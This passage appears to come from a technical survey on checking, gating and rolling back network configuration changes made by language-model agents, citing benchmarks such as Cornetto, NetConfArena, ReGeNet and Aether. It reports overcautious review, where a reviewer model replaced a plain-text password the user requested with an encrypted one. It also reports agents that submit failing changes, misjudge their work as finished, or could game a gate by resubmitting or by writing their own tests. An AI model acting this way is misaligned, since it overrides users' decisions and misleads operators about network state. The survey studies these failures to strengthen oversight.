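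Alibaba Cloud uses a verifier called Hoyan to simulate planned changes to the network that connects its data centres. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Alibaba had by then run Hoyan for more than two years and used it for all critical configuration updates. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network had grown to more than 2,000 routers, millions of prefixes and billions of traffic flows. With ten servers, Hoyan simulates the routes in 6.6 minutes and the traffic in 3.6 minutes.

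Hoyan handles about 100 requests a week and prevents about ten incidents a year, or roughly one for every 500 requests. Yuan and colleagues also say that it helped reduce the share of network incidents caused by misconfiguration from 56% to 5%. If other kinds of incident stayed equally common, misconfiguration incidents would have fallen by about 96%. The true fall could be smaller, because a rise in other incidents would also lower the share. Alibaba also changed much else about its network in those years, so Hoyan may not account for the whole fall. These measurements were made by the engineers who built Hoyan, but they cover years of daily use on a live network, and there is far less evidence for any safeguard designed for agents.

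Some networks are too large for existing tools to check. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *S2* that earlier verifiers could not handle networks with more than 10,000 switches or a billion routes, a size they call common for large providers. *S2* spreads the work over several machines, as Hoyan now does.

Brown and colleagues consider the lack of automation the main barrier to wider use of pre-change checks, because in many companies the exact change does not exist until an engineer logs in to a router and types it. An agent would remove this obstacle if it had to submit its change as text before anything was applied, but not if it could type commands directly into the router.

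*From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture in which language models draft changes and a separately governed process carries them out. Verifiers' record in production makes it reasonable to require that changes pass one before they are carried out. But as Bilal and colleagues caution, that record does not show that an agent has used a verifier successfully. Researchers have begun to test agents and verifiers together.

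### Specifications that nobody wrote

If the example network's operator had specified only "A reaches 10.2.0.0/16", the verifier would have approved the agent's filter. A passing result shows only that a change meets the listed specifications, and few networks have a complete list. Brown and colleagues list the lack of formal specifications among the difficulties they expected and encountered.

One response is to extract specifications from a working configuration. For their experiments, Asadli and colleagues did this using a program called Config2Spec, which produces statements about who can reach what. This suits tests that start from a correct configuration. On a live network, the program would also record existing mistakes as requirements. If someone ran it on the example network before the repair, it might produce the requirement that A not reach the booking system.

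Alibaba's operators instead describe what a change should do and what it should leave alone. Of the 12 types of change that Hoyan supports, nine need more than a test of whether one place can reach another. Yuan and colleagues designed a small language for comparing the routing tables before (PRE) and after (POST) a change. For the repair in the example, the operator could write

$$\text{prefix} \neq 10.2.0.0/16 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{PRE} = \text{POST},$$

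which means that routes to everything except the booking system must stay the same. The agent's filter fails this test because A gains a route to payroll, even if nobody has ever written a rule about guests. The method seems well suited to agents, whose tasks are usually narrow and whose side effects are hard to foresee. It gives less protection when a change is meant to affect many routes, and it cannot find a fault that was there before.

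Specifications can also be too strict. "Host A should reach service B" fails in many healthy networks because it also covers packets with forged source addresses, which the network should drop. Batfish now searches only plausible packets by default. Without this default, an agent that tried to clear every violation might change a firewall that was correctly dropping such packets.

### Models that differ from real routers

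A verifier's results are only as accurate as its model of the router software. For example, Cloudflare's route leak in January 2026 depended on how one make of router defines an "internal" route. A verifier that used a narrower definition would have missed the problem.

Brown and colleagues found that discrepancies between the model and real routers usually came from behaviour that no manual describes, and rarely from differences between versions of router software, which people commonly blame. For example, a configuration may apply a routing policy that is not defined anywhere, and the manufacturer's documentation does not specify whether the router will then accept every announcement or none. Since 2019 the Batfish team has built such cases on emulated routers and compared the results with the model every day. Alibaba compares Hoyan's predictions with its live network and has found 16 more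 behaviours specific to one manufacturer. These comparisons reduce errors, but they cannot cover combinations of settings that nobody has tried.

Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* that hand-built models are the main reason so few operators use verifiers. They draw on interviews with network engineers and their own experience at a large operator. Brown and colleagues emphasize missing automation instead, but the two explanations may apply to different companies. An operator that already automates its changes will next run into features that the verifier does not support. Alibaba, for example, could not run Batfish on its network for comparison because Batfish did not support equipment from some of Alibaba's main suppliers.

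Krentsel and colleagues propose running the manufacturers' own router software in an emulator instead of modelling its behaviour. Their prototype loads the proposed configuration, waits for the routes to settle, then copies the forwarding tables and applies the same kind of packet analysis that Batfish uses. In early results, it accurately verified configurations that earlier tools could not test. Emulation needs much more computing power and time than a model, as *Aether* (2026) notes, and it still leaves out the behaviour of specialised router hardware.

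Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever object in *Self-evolving network verifiers* (2026) that each emulation tests only one environment. An emulation with every link up cannot show that the backup link would let guests into payroll. They concede that checking, for example, all single-link failures may be quicker with one emulation per failure than with a badly written formula. For larger combinations of failures, they want to keep the model but have a coding agent write it and judge its correctness against real router software.

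Their system compares the model with a trusted source of routes, such as an emulated network, for one configuration and one environment $e$ at a time. If $r$ is a route in the trusted result and $r^{\#}$ is the model's version of it, the model must pass two tests:

$$e \wedge \bigwedge_{r}\,(r = r^{\#}) \ \text{has a solution}, \qquad e \wedge \bigvee_{r}\,(r \neq r^{\#}) \ \text{has none}.$$

The model must allow the real outcome and no other. When a test fails, the coding agent edits the model and the system repeats all the tests. Another agent reads the new code and invents harder test cases.

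The coding agent added three routing features to a 3,000-line verifier when it ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5, and each run cost $19 to $42. It failed on all three when it ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For one feature, the agents first followed the published standard on how a router chooses between routes. The trusted source used a different order, so tests failed and the agents switched to that order.

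For two of the three features, though, the trusted source was Batfish, which is itself a hand-built model, so matching it does not show that the results match real routers. As Protogeros and colleagues say, passing several hundred tests does not prove a model correct, although hand-written verifiers also lack such a proof and contain bugs. The tests measured only correctness, and one finished model could not answer a question about 18 routers within 20 minutes. After a general instruction to make the model scale, the agent cut the time to 0.4 seconds.

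### Overload and faults during an update

Reachability tests ignore how much traffic a link can carry, so a change can pass them and still make the network too slow to use. They would not predict congestion like that between Miami and Atlanta in the Cloudflare leak. Once Hoyan had stopped most reachability incidents at Alibaba, overloaded links became one of the main remaining types of incident. From 2020, Alibaba's engineers added a simulation that sends recorded traffic through the predicted network and reports any link above a set limit. This catches changes that would overload a link under known traffic, but not overloads caused by a sudden rise in demand.

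Too many routes can also overload the routers, as happened at Rogers. A simulation that computes only the final routing tables would show those routers working normally with very large tables. Hoyan's language can count routes, so an operator could set a maximum, but only if they had already thought of this danger.

Faults that last for seconds or minutes are harder to catch, because most verifiers check the network after its routes have settled. Suppose the example network has no backup link, and its engineers adopt both the broad filter on B and the packet filter on A. The finished configuration satisfies both specifications, but if they change B first, guests can reach payroll until A's packet filter is in place. Changing A first avoids this.

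An operator can run the verifier on every intermediate configuration if the routers change in a fixed order, which takes nine extra runs for a change to ten routers. If the ten routers can change in any order, there are 1,022 possible mixtures of old and new configurations. Even with a safe order, routers may briefly forward packets along paths that no longer work, because they need time to pass on new announcements.

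Emulated routers also go through such transitions. Protogeros and colleagues suggest using observations from emulation to build better models, although their own system compares only settled routes. Asadli and colleagues propose giving agents live routing tables and packet traces. These could expose brief faults and slow links that an analysis of configuration files misses, but the data are available only once the change is under way.

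## Tests of agents whose network changes are verified

A verifier can give an agent feedback or act as a gate on its changes. With feedback, the agent can call the verifier as a tool while it works, and it decides what to do about the results. With a gate, the verifier checks the finished change, and software refuses to apply it if a specification fails. In the example with three routers, feedback would show the agent that its broad filter lets guests reach payroll. The agent could then narrow the filter or submit it anyway. A gate would block the broad filter whatever the agent concluded, but it would not supply a better one, so staff would still have no access to the booking system.

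An operator might want a verifier both to give an agent feedback, which can improve a change, and to block changes that fail. Researchers have mostly tested feedback. Asadli and colleagues let agents call a verifier but also let them submit changes that fail. *Aether* comes closest to blocking changes, but it tests changes that somebody else made and leaves the decision to a person. Other benchmarks use tests only to score an agent's work after it has finished.

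The idea of combining language models with verifiers goes back at least to 2023, when Mondal, Tang and colleagues asked in a workshop paper what language models need in order to produce correct router configurations. In *Config But Verify! ReGeNet*, Zilberman, Krief and colleagues (2026) group Mondal's verifiers with Batfish as formal methods that give rigorous guarantees but need complete, valid configurations.

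### The Cornetto benchmark

*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Cornetto, a set of 231 broken networks that tests whether a model can repair a configuration without breaking something else. Companies keep their configurations private, so the researchers generated working ones for real network layouts of 20 to 754 routers and added faults. The 27 types of fault include a wrong subnet mask, a "permit" rule changed to "deny", and a missing filter on outgoing announcements, which resembles the edit behind Cloudflare's route leak.

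Each network has one to eight faults. The researchers chose 50 combinations so that every pair of fault types occurs together at least once, and added each type on its own, for a total of 77 sets of faults. They applied each set to a small, a medium and a large network. On average, the faults change 0.44% of the configuration lines and violate 6.8% of the network's specifications. In the worst case, they violate about half of the specifications.

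Software extracted the specifications from each correct configuration. They comprise every true statement of four kinds: that a router can reach a block of addresses, that it cannot, that its traffic passes through a particular router, or that its traffic spreads over a certain number of paths. The networks had an average of 12,700 statements each. The model receives a map of the network, the broken configuration files and a list of the statements that no longer hold. This list of symptoms is complete and correct, so the model has much better information than a help-desk ticket would provide.

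The two main scores count specifications. Let $F$ be the number of violated specifications that the repair restores, $U$ the number that it leaves violated, and $R$ the number that held before the repair and fail after it. Then

$$\text{fix score} = \frac{F}{F+U+R}, \qquad \text{regression rate} = \frac{R}{F+U+R}.$$

Suppose a fault violates 20 specifications, and a repair restores 12 of them but newly breaks 4 others. Its fix score is $12/24 = 0.50$ and its regression rate is $4/24 \approx 0.17$. Without the new violations, the fix score would have been $12/20 = 0.60$ and the regression rate 0, so regressions also lower the fix score. The regression rate is a share of the specifications broken before or after the repair, and leaves out the thousands that held throughout. Both scores weight all specifications equally, whether they concern emergency calls or a printer.

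Protogeros and colleagues gave nine models one attempt at each network, without a verifier. The table shows four of the models. A complete repair restores every violated specification without breaking any others.

| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Complete repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
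| GPT-5 mini | 33.9% | 12.8% | 16.9% |

A gate that required every specification to hold would have rejected about three-quarters of GPT-5.2's repairs. Each rejection would have been correct, but the operator would still have had a broken network. A more lenient gate could accept partial repairs that caused no regressions, but the averages do not show how many repairs would pass it.

Claude 4.5 Opus restored less than GPT-5.2 but did less damage, and the two made complete repairs almost equally often. The small open model GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest regression rate, 2.0%, but restored only 1.7%. A model can get a low regression rate by making very few edits, so the rate means little without the fix score.

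Models had particular trouble with several faults at once, often finding and repairing only some of them before stopping. They usually did better when given every router's configuration than when given only the faulty files, even though the full set included far more irrelevant text. Protogeros and colleagues concluded that repair should proceed in steps, with a verifier checking the result before anyone applies it.

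### What changed when agents could call the verifier

Asadli and colleagues tested that proposal in June 2026 on the same 231 networks. Their ReAct agent looks up the failing specifications, the map and individual routers' files as it needs them. It has up to 30 steps and edits a working copy, so a bad attempt does no harm.

The researchers first switched the verifier off to measure what the loop achieved alone. GPT-5 mini's fix score rose from 33.9% to 45.2%, and its regression rate fell from about 13% to 4.4%. The smaller open models' regression rates, which had been as high as 34.2% in a single attempt, fell below 6%. Much of the safety gain therefore came from selective reading and gradual editing, without any verification results.

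With the verifier on, the agent could ask at any point which specifications it had restored, which still failed and which it had newly broken. The researchers made this comparison for two models. The last column of the table is 100% minus the sum of the other two shares.

| Model | Verifier feedback | Fix score | Regression rate | Left broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Off | 45.2% | 4.4% | 50.4% |
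| GPT-5 mini | On | 40.8% | 1.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Off | 18.6% | 5.6% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | On | 20.0% | 2.9% | 77.1% |

Feedback made both models safer. Qwen3.5-9B also restored slightly more, whereas GPT-5 mini restored less. Both left a larger share of specifications broken than before.

Withdrawing a harmful edit can make a repair safer but less successful. Suppose the repair in the earlier example consisted of two edits, the first of which restored 7 specifications, while the second restored 5 but broke 4 others. If the verifier reports the regressions and the agent withdraws the second edit, 7 specifications are working again and 13 are still broken. The regression rate falls from 0.17 to 0, but the fix score also falls, from 0.50 to 0.35. The agent's undo tool removes every edit since the last successful verification, so an agent that made both edits before checking could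 lose the first edit as well.

Asadli and colleagues suggest that verification made GPT-5 mini more conservative. The agent may also have had less information about the network, because it used steps for checks that it would otherwise have used to read files. The average cost per network fell from 9.1 to 4.9 cents with the verifier on, which the researchers attribute to the long configuration files that the agent reads when it cannot verify. When they put the whole network description into the prompt at the start and kept the verifier on, GPT-5 mini's fix score rose to 49.1% and its regression rate stayed at 1.3%. Both figures are better than without the verifier, so verification does not seem to lower the fix score inevitably. The comparison lacks a run with the full description and no verifier, which would show how much the description contributed on its own. Qwen3.5-9B did worse with the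 full description, probably because small models have trouble finding the relevant lines in a long text.

The smaller differences may be due to chance. GPT-5 mini scored 42.7% with 20 steps and 40.8% with 30, and the researchers partly attribute this 1.9-point drop to randomness. Qwen3.5-9B's gain was smaller, at 1.4 points. The fall in regressions is more convincing because it is large relative to the starting rates and appeared in both models. Both models are small, though, and GPT-5.2 had a higher fix score in a single attempt than either did with tools. Larger models might use the feedback better or need it less.

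The prompt told agents always to verify before submitting, but the software did not enforce this, so the study did not test a gate. On average, agents called the verifier only two or three times per network. Most also used up all their steps, and the software then submitted the working copy as it stood. This helps explain why some regressions remained even though the agent could have seen them all. A gate could instead have submitted the last version without regressions. Asadli and colleagues leave such checks, and human approval of risky changes, to future work.

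A verified repair can also come with a wrong explanation. The agents had to describe the faults, and three language models compared their descriptions with the actual faults. Agents tended to score lower on these descriptions than the same models had in a single attempt, because they named more faults that did not exist. An engineer should not assume that the verifier has also checked the explanation.

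### Agents that act directly on emulated networks

Cornetto's agents can try an edit and discard it. An agent that types commands into a running network has no such freedom, and Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *NetArena*, scored this separately. Their software carries out each of the agent's actions in an emulator. A run counts as safe only if

$$s_t \models C \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, T,$$

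where $s_t$ is the state of the network after action $t$ and $C$ is the set of constraints. An agent can therefore restore the network and still fail on safety, for example by deleting a running program along the way. The emulator served as a scorer here, not as a gate, since unsafe actions took effect.

The agents ran on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both now old, and solved 24% of the tasks on average. NetArena's finding about sample size is less dated. A ReAct agent on GPT-4o and a simpler agent on the Qwen model looked about equally safe on 150 Kubernetes tasks, but the GPT-4o agent was noticeably less safe on 2,000. If the true success rate is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 150 tasks and 2 points with 2,000. An operator who tests an agent on a few dozen changes could easily miss an important difference.

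*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) used more realistic equipment. In this benchmark, agents receive a written request and configure several emulated routers that run a manufacturer's own software. They can inspect the network with commands such as ping, and hidden tests score the final result. With its "thinking" mode off, DeepSeek-V4 Pro passed 85.2% of 480 tasks, while Qwen3-8B passed 4.6%. The networks are small and the tasks come from manuals and tutorials, so the higher figure does not mean that network configuration is nearly solved.

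Ordinary diagnostic commands gave these agents a kind of feedback, which helped in one successful run. The agent had to apply different rules to traffic for three address blocks. When it added a rule for the third block on one router, the router accepted the command but silently replaced the first block's rule, because both applied to the same interface and direction. The agent found the problem when it looked up the routes on a neighbouring router. It then restored the first block's rule and moved the third block's rule elsewhere.

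Agents were less reliable at judging when they had finished. About 4% of the solutions DeepSeek-V4 Pro chose to submit failed the hidden tests, compared with about half for Qwen3-32B with thinking on. An agent's own decision that a change is ready is therefore a poor substitute for an independent check, at least with weaker models.

### A language model as the checker

ReGeNet, which Zilberman and colleagues published in November 2026, replaces the verifier with another language model. One agent edits the configuration and the network map, and a second agent reviews the result and approves it or sends it back with comments. In one example, a user asks for three new workstations, but the switch has no free ports. The first agent proposes plugging them into the department's router. The reviewer objects that this violates design standards and suggests adding a switch. A formal verifier would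 catch this only if someone had written the design standard as a specification.

The measured benefit of review was small. On ten scenarios based on Cisco certification exercises, review raised the average score of GPT-4.1-mini from 87.3 to 88.2 out of 100. The score of o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, did not change significantly (87.6 without review, 87.4 with it). The reviewer sent back about 20% of the solutions. Of those, 33% improved with GPT-4.1-mini and 27% with o4-mini.

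Zilberman and colleagues examined 32 cases in which the score fell after review. In 31%, the reviewer had found a real problem but recommended the wrong remedy. In 16%, it objected to correct work. In another 19%, it pushed for stronger security than the user had asked for. One user explicitly requested a plain-text password but received an encrypted one after review. Encryption may be better practice, but the operator would then be wrong about how the device was configured. A further 25% were probably not real declines, because the language model used for scoring had scored the same requirements inconsistently.

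The scoring is the main weakness of these results. GPT-4o compared the configurations with a list of requirements, but nobody loaded the configurations into a router or an emulator. A gain of one point is hard to interpret when the judge is inconsistent. The reviewer also ran on the same model as the agent it reviewed, so the two are likely to make the same mistakes. Zilberman and colleagues expect a reviewer from a different model family to be more useful, and propose adding a formal verifier after the review.

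### Tests of changes that other people made

Aether, from researchers at Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom, tests network changes written by a person or another program. Its agents, which run on GPT-4o, read the description of a change's purpose, plan suitable tests and run them with tools such as Batfish. An engineer sees the results and decides whether to deploy the change.

The researchers prepared a correct and a faulty version of eight typical changes. Aether flagged 94% of the faulty versions. Its precision was 64%, meaning that 64% of the changes it flagged were in fact faulty. Because the test contained as many correct changes as faulty ones, the share $x$ of correct changes that it flagged follows roughly from

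$$\frac{0.94}{0.94 + x} = 0.64, \qquad x \approx 0.53.$$

Aether thus raised an alarm about half of the correct changes as well. Most changes in practice are correct, so most alarms would be false. If 5 of 100 changes were faulty, Aether would flag nearly all 5, along with about 50 of the other 95. The researchers consider the overhead acceptable, but engineers who see ten false alarms for each real one may stop reading the alarms. Precision rises to 89% if only the test aimed at the main fault counts, but an operator does not know beforehand which test that will be.

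Aether did worst on router maintenance, where it missed 40% of the faulty changes. The fault in these changes was in a backup path that carries no traffic until another path fails.

The researchers also replayed two past incidents on a laboratory copy of a large internet provider's network, with 25 routers and more than 30,000 lines of configuration. In one incident, routes had circulated in a loop between two parts of the network. In the other, half of the traffic had disappeared because the core routers split it between two routers, one of which lacked the necessary routes. A general test that sent a single stream of traffic would have missed this fault half of the time. Aether's agents knew the purpose of the change and could test for the specific routes. They rejected the faulty change every time in both incidents, after six to seven minutes. However, a quarter of the individual test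 plans for the routing loop did not test whether traffic could get from end to end.

### Who writes the specification when an agent writes the change

Cornetto can supply thousands of correct specifications because the researchers have the correct configuration. An operator who still had that configuration could restore it. If the network has since changed for good reasons, some specifications extracted from an old configuration will no longer apply, and someone will have to decide which ones still matter.

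The quality of the verifier's feedback depends on the specifications it checks. In the study by Asadli and colleagues, the verifier reported on the same specifications that were later used to score the agent. An agent on a real network might have 50 specifications instead of 12,700, and could cause regressions that neither it nor a gate would detect. Researchers could measure the effect of missing specifications by showing an agent only a tenth of Cornetto's and scoring its repair against all of them.

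If the agent writes the missing specifications, a single misunderstanding can affect both the change and its test. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that ignored the link addresses in its task, which began with 192.168, and designed its own scheme with addresses that began with 10. The resulting configuration was coherent, but it failed the hidden tests because they used the requested addresses. If the agent had also written the tests, it would probably have used its own addresses there too, and the change would have passed. Running the agent's test on the old network first would not have exposed the mistake, because the test would have failed before the change and passed after it, as a correct test would.

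Liu and colleagues faced the same danger because a language model drafted their hidden tests. Human reviewers compared each test with the written request. Scripts then applied a reference solution to emulated routers and ran the tests on them. Running the tests this way can reveal a false belief about how a protocol works, but not a misreading of the request, so the human review was also necessary.

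Even these tests check for an unwanted effect only if the request explicitly forbids it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a configuration could pass every test and still leak routes or break connections elsewhere. Comparing the whole network before and after the change, as Alibaba's operators do, would catch more of these side effects.

This suggests that the operator should write or confirm the few specifications that state the purpose of the change, and software should derive the rest from what already works. The agent can draft the operator's specifications but should not be able to edit them after approval. SDO, the agent that stores its own playbooks, similarly leaves its health checks to a separate agent.

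An operator's confirmation helps only if the operator notices when a request has several meanings, such as "the branch offices should reach the data centres". The benchmarks mostly avoid ambiguous requests. Cornetto gives the model formal specifications, and NetConfArena's reviewers removed ambiguous wording before any agent saw a task. The results therefore do not show how often an agent would choose the wrong meaning, or whether it would ask for clarification. Zilberman and colleagues propose that a language model interpret incomplete requests and a formal tool check the resulting configuration, but they have not built such a system.

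### From benchmarks to live networks

None of these experiments took place on a live network. The table shows what each one checked and what happened after a failed check.

| System | Who writes the change | What checks it | After a failed check | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornetto, single attempt | A language model | Formal verifier | Lower score | Simulated networks of up to 754 routers |
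| ETH Zurich agents on Cornetto | An agent | The same verifier | The agent may revise the change or submit it anyway | The same networks |
| NetArena | An agent | Emulator | Lower score | Simplified emulated networks |
| NetConfArena | An agent | Hidden tests | Lower score | Small networks of emulated routers |
| ReGeNet | An agent | Another language model | Comments and a new attempt | Configuration files only |
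| Aether | A person or other software | Tests that agents plan and run | A person decides | Prepared scenarios and a copy of a provider's network |

Several of Cornetto's simplifications would matter in production. Batfish supplied both the feedback and the final score in the ETH Zurich study, so any difference between its model and real routers would have gone unnoticed. The specifications describe each network with every link working, so an agent could earn a perfect score with a repair that fails as soon as a backup link takes over. Protogeros and colleagues considered it too early to test link failures while models still had trouble with networks whose links all worked.

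How well a gate enforces the listed specifications depends on the verifier, which researchers can test without an agent. They would need an agent to measure other effects, including how many good repairs the gate approves and how much damage approved changes cause that the specifications don't cover. An operator could study these effects without risk by having an agent propose changes for real requests, running the proposals through a gate and comparing them with what the engineers did.

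Such a trial should also count attempts. An agent that can resubmit after every rejection is in effect searching for a change that passes, and it may find a gap in the specifications instead of a correct repair. If each flawed attempt has a 2% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. A gate that looks strict for a single change can therefore be much weaker against repeated attempts, unless the task goes to an engineer after a few rejections.

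## Limiting and undoing a change once it is under way

A change can pass every check and still fail on the live network, because real routers differ from the verifier's model or because nobody specified the requirement that the change breaks. Operators therefore limit how much a change can affect at first, and they prepare a way to undo it before they begin.

### Starting small and watching

Suppose an agent has approval to edit a filter on 200 branch-office routers. Release software first saves each router's current configuration where the agent cannot edit it. It then applies the change to a few routers and monitors measurements chosen in advance, such as packet loss, processor load and the number of routes each router holds. If these stay within set limits for, say, 15 minutes, the software moves on to a larger group. Otherwise it restores the saved configurations. Ordinary software can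 make this decision, and probably should, because the agents tested on SREGym tended to interpret new evidence as support for their first idea.

The first group needs to resemble the rest. If the new filter fails on ten of the 200 routers because they run an old software version, testing two routers picked at random will reveal the fault only about 10% of the time, and testing 20 will reveal it about 66% of the time. Including one router running each software version would reveal it every time.

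A change made to only a few routers can still have wide effects. Cloudflare's route leak in January 2026 came from a single router in Miami. When a change affects what a router announces to other companies, reversing it quickly matters more than limiting how many routers receive it first.

Companies have often released configuration less carefully than code. Cloudflare wrote in May 2026 that its teams had been able to release configuration gradually, but this took each team a lot of work, so they did it inconsistently. Its new internal system, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the effects and rolls back automatically by default.

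A rollback is itself a change and can go wrong in the same ways. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), engineers dealing with overloaded network gateways on September 30 decided to reverse an earlier performance change. They began in one region and checked the results there first. The rollback started 80 minutes after they had identified the change, so such caution can prolong an outage.

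### A change that reverts unless someone confirms it

An engineer who changes a router remotely can lose the connection to it as a result. In *junos config commit question* (DeLong, 2022), an exchange on a network operators' mailing list, a colleague of DeLong's pointed out that a manual rollback command is useless once the router is out of reach.

Many routers can undo a change automatically through a "confirmed commit". *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011), a standard for configuring network devices, describes how it works. The engineer or agent prepares a candidate configuration, which does not affect traffic, and then commits it with a timer. The new configuration takes effect at once. If no second, confirming commit arrives before the timer runs out, after ten minutes by default, the router restores the previous configuration. It also does so if it reboots before the change is confirmed or,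 unless told otherwise, if the session that made the change ends.

Automatic rollback might have shortened the Rogers outage, in which staff could neither reach their routers nor tell which change to undo. A timer on the routers that had lost their filter would have restored the filter without staff intervention. However, the core routers had already crashed and might still have needed a restart.

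With an agent, the protection depends mainly on what triggers the confirmation. An agent that always sends the second commit gets no protection from the timer unless it has cut off its own access. One of Juniper's management platforms is safer because software checks the device after the change and confirms only if the check succeeds. The check has to cover more than whether the device is reachable. Cloudflare's router in Miami apparently stayed reachable throughout the leak, so a test of the management connection would have confirmed the bad change. A limit on the number of announced routes could have stopped the leak.

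The rollback timer has weaknesses. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains that a program can postpone the deadline indefinitely by repeating the temporary commit, so an operator should cap the total time. Enns warns that the automatic reversal can also remove changes that someone else made in the meantime, unless the first user locked the configuration. People also forget to confirm good changes, and the router then undoes them. One engineer on the NANOG mailing list sets an egg timer beside the keyboard as a reminder.

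Changes to several devices are harder, because if one router in a private network between offices accepts a new definition and another rejects it, neither the old network nor the new one works. Enns recommends locking all the devices, saving their configurations, applying and testing the change on every device, and restoring them all if any step fails. This shortens the time in which a failure can leave the network half changed, but the standard calls a complete guarantee across devices "prohibitively expensive".

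### Undo and retry in Stratus

Stratus, the research agent that Clark and colleagues tested on SREGym, applies the same idea to cloud repairs. It divides the work among four agents (Chen, Pan and colleagues, *STRATUS*, 2025). One detects failures and one diagnoses them, both with read-only commands. A third plans and carries out the repair, and a fourth undoes it if it fails. A fixed program, not a language model, decides which agent runs next.

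To decide whether a repair has failed, Stratus measures the severity of the system's state $s$ as

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|,$$

where $A$ is the set of active alerts, $V$ the set of broken service commitments, $L$ the set of unhealthy machines, and the weights $w_i$ are positive. A total crash has infinite severity. With every weight set to 1, ten alerts, three broken commitments and two unhealthy machines give a severity of 15.

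The repair agent works in transactions, each a group of at most 20 commands. Stratus records the state $s_{\text{pre}}$ before the group runs, and compares it with the state $s_{\text{post}}$ afterwards. It keeps the changes only if the system has not crashed and

$$\mu(s_{\text{post}}) \le \mu(s_{\text{pre}}).$$

Otherwise the undo agent restores $s_{\text{pre}}$, and the repair agent can try another plan, up to nine times. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade first raises severity from 15 to 22 because it stops a program, then lowers it to 11, so Stratus keeps the upgrade. In another, the upgrade installs a faulty version and severity climbs to 30, so Stratus undoes the upgrade and severity returns to 15.

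Chen and colleagues call the resulting property transactional no-regression: after any finished transaction, severity is no higher than when the incident began. The proof is short. Reading changes nothing, a kept transaction does not raise severity, and an undone one returns it to its earlier value. It rests on three stated assumptions:

- Only one agent can change the system at a time.
- Undo restores the earlier state exactly.
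- Each transaction has a limited number of commands.

The proof also assumes that only the agents can change the system. A real failure may spread while the agents are reading logs, and severity then rises whatever they do. The guarantee also does not cover the states in the middle of a transaction. These states, which Chen and colleagues call "hidden", are hidden only from the other agents, so customers would experience the rise from 15 to 30. The severity measure can also miss harm. A repair that installs a version with known security holes, as in the attacks by Pasquini and colleagues, may clear every alert and lower the measured severity.

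Stratus relies on Kubernetes to make undo practical. Kubernetes keeps a description of how the system should look and continually adjusts the system to match. Stratus puts each change on a stack with the earlier description, and the undo agent works backwards through the stack. Stratus rejects commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not recognise every destructive command, and that an application's own data and its interactions with outside systems may need additional safeguards.

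The researchers tested Stratus with GPT-4o, now an old model, on the repair problems in AIOpsLab and ITBench. The table shows how many problems Stratus solved with parts of the mechanism switched off.

| Version of Stratus | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 | 9 |
| Retry without undo | 3 | 9 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 2 |

Retrying helped Stratus on both tests, but undo helped only on AIOpsLab. A restart was enough to fix eight ITBench problems, so failed attempts left little to undo. The AIOpsLab result supports the idea that a failed repair makes the next one harder, although it comes from only 13 problems. The best of the other agents, using the same model, solved six of the 13. Stratus averaged 88 cents and about 14 minutes per problem, compared with 21 cents and four minutes for that agent. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Stratus later fixed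 most of the SREGym problems that Clark and colleagues set.

More than 30% of the AIOpsLab problems needed at least five retries. On a live service, that could mean five failed repairs that affect customers, even if each is reversed. No published evidence shows this happening on a live service yet. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, lists Stratus's rollback among practices supported mainly by evidence from code repositories and test systems.

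### When the saved state is also faulty

Stratus's assumption that a change can be undone exactly is the easiest of its three to break. An outage of Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that receives web traffic for many companies' sites, shows how this can happen, although no agent was involved. On October 29, 2025, an incompatible configuration spread across the service worldwide. Microsoft had software to block such changes, but a defect let this one bypass the checks, according to a company statement quoted by The Stack.

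Microsoft then followed its procedures. InfoQ (2025) reports that the company blocked all further configuration changes at 17:30 UTC and began to deploy the "last known good" configuration at 17:40. According to the technical blogger mohitmishra786, in *Technical Autopsy of the Azure Front Door Configuration Failure*, the saved configuration itself contained incompatible customer settings, so engineers could not simply restore it and spent about two hours removing those settings by hand. Each site then had to reload some 750,000 customer profiles, which took another four hours. The blogger puts the whole recovery at 8.5 hours.

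The statement in The Stack confirms that Microsoft had to reload configurations on many machines and return traffic gradually to avoid overloading them. It does not mention a faulty snapshot, so that detail comes only from the blog.

A saved configuration can include a fault if the fault takes longer to appear than the system waits before marking a configuration as good. For example, if software saves a new "good" copy after five healthy minutes and a bad setting crashes machines after ten, the copy will include the bad setting, and rolling back to it will cause the crash again. Keeping several older copies helps, as does regularly testing a restore on spare equipment. Microsoft has added a process to each server that tries every configuration change in isolation before live traffic depends on it. It also considers about ten minutes a practical target for automatically returning to the last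 good configuration.

An agent running the rollback would have had the same snapshot to work from. Under Stratus's rule, it could have detected that severity was still high, but it would have had no clean state to restore.

### Narrower commands and separate roles

Rollback is easier if an agent requests whole operations instead of typing individual commands. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on an emulated provider network. With a raw command line, the agent could type anything. With a typed, transactional interface, it submitted a structured request for an operation, such as connecting a site to a customer's network. Ordinary software then checked the request, applied the change to all the routers involved, tested the result and reversed the change if the test failed.

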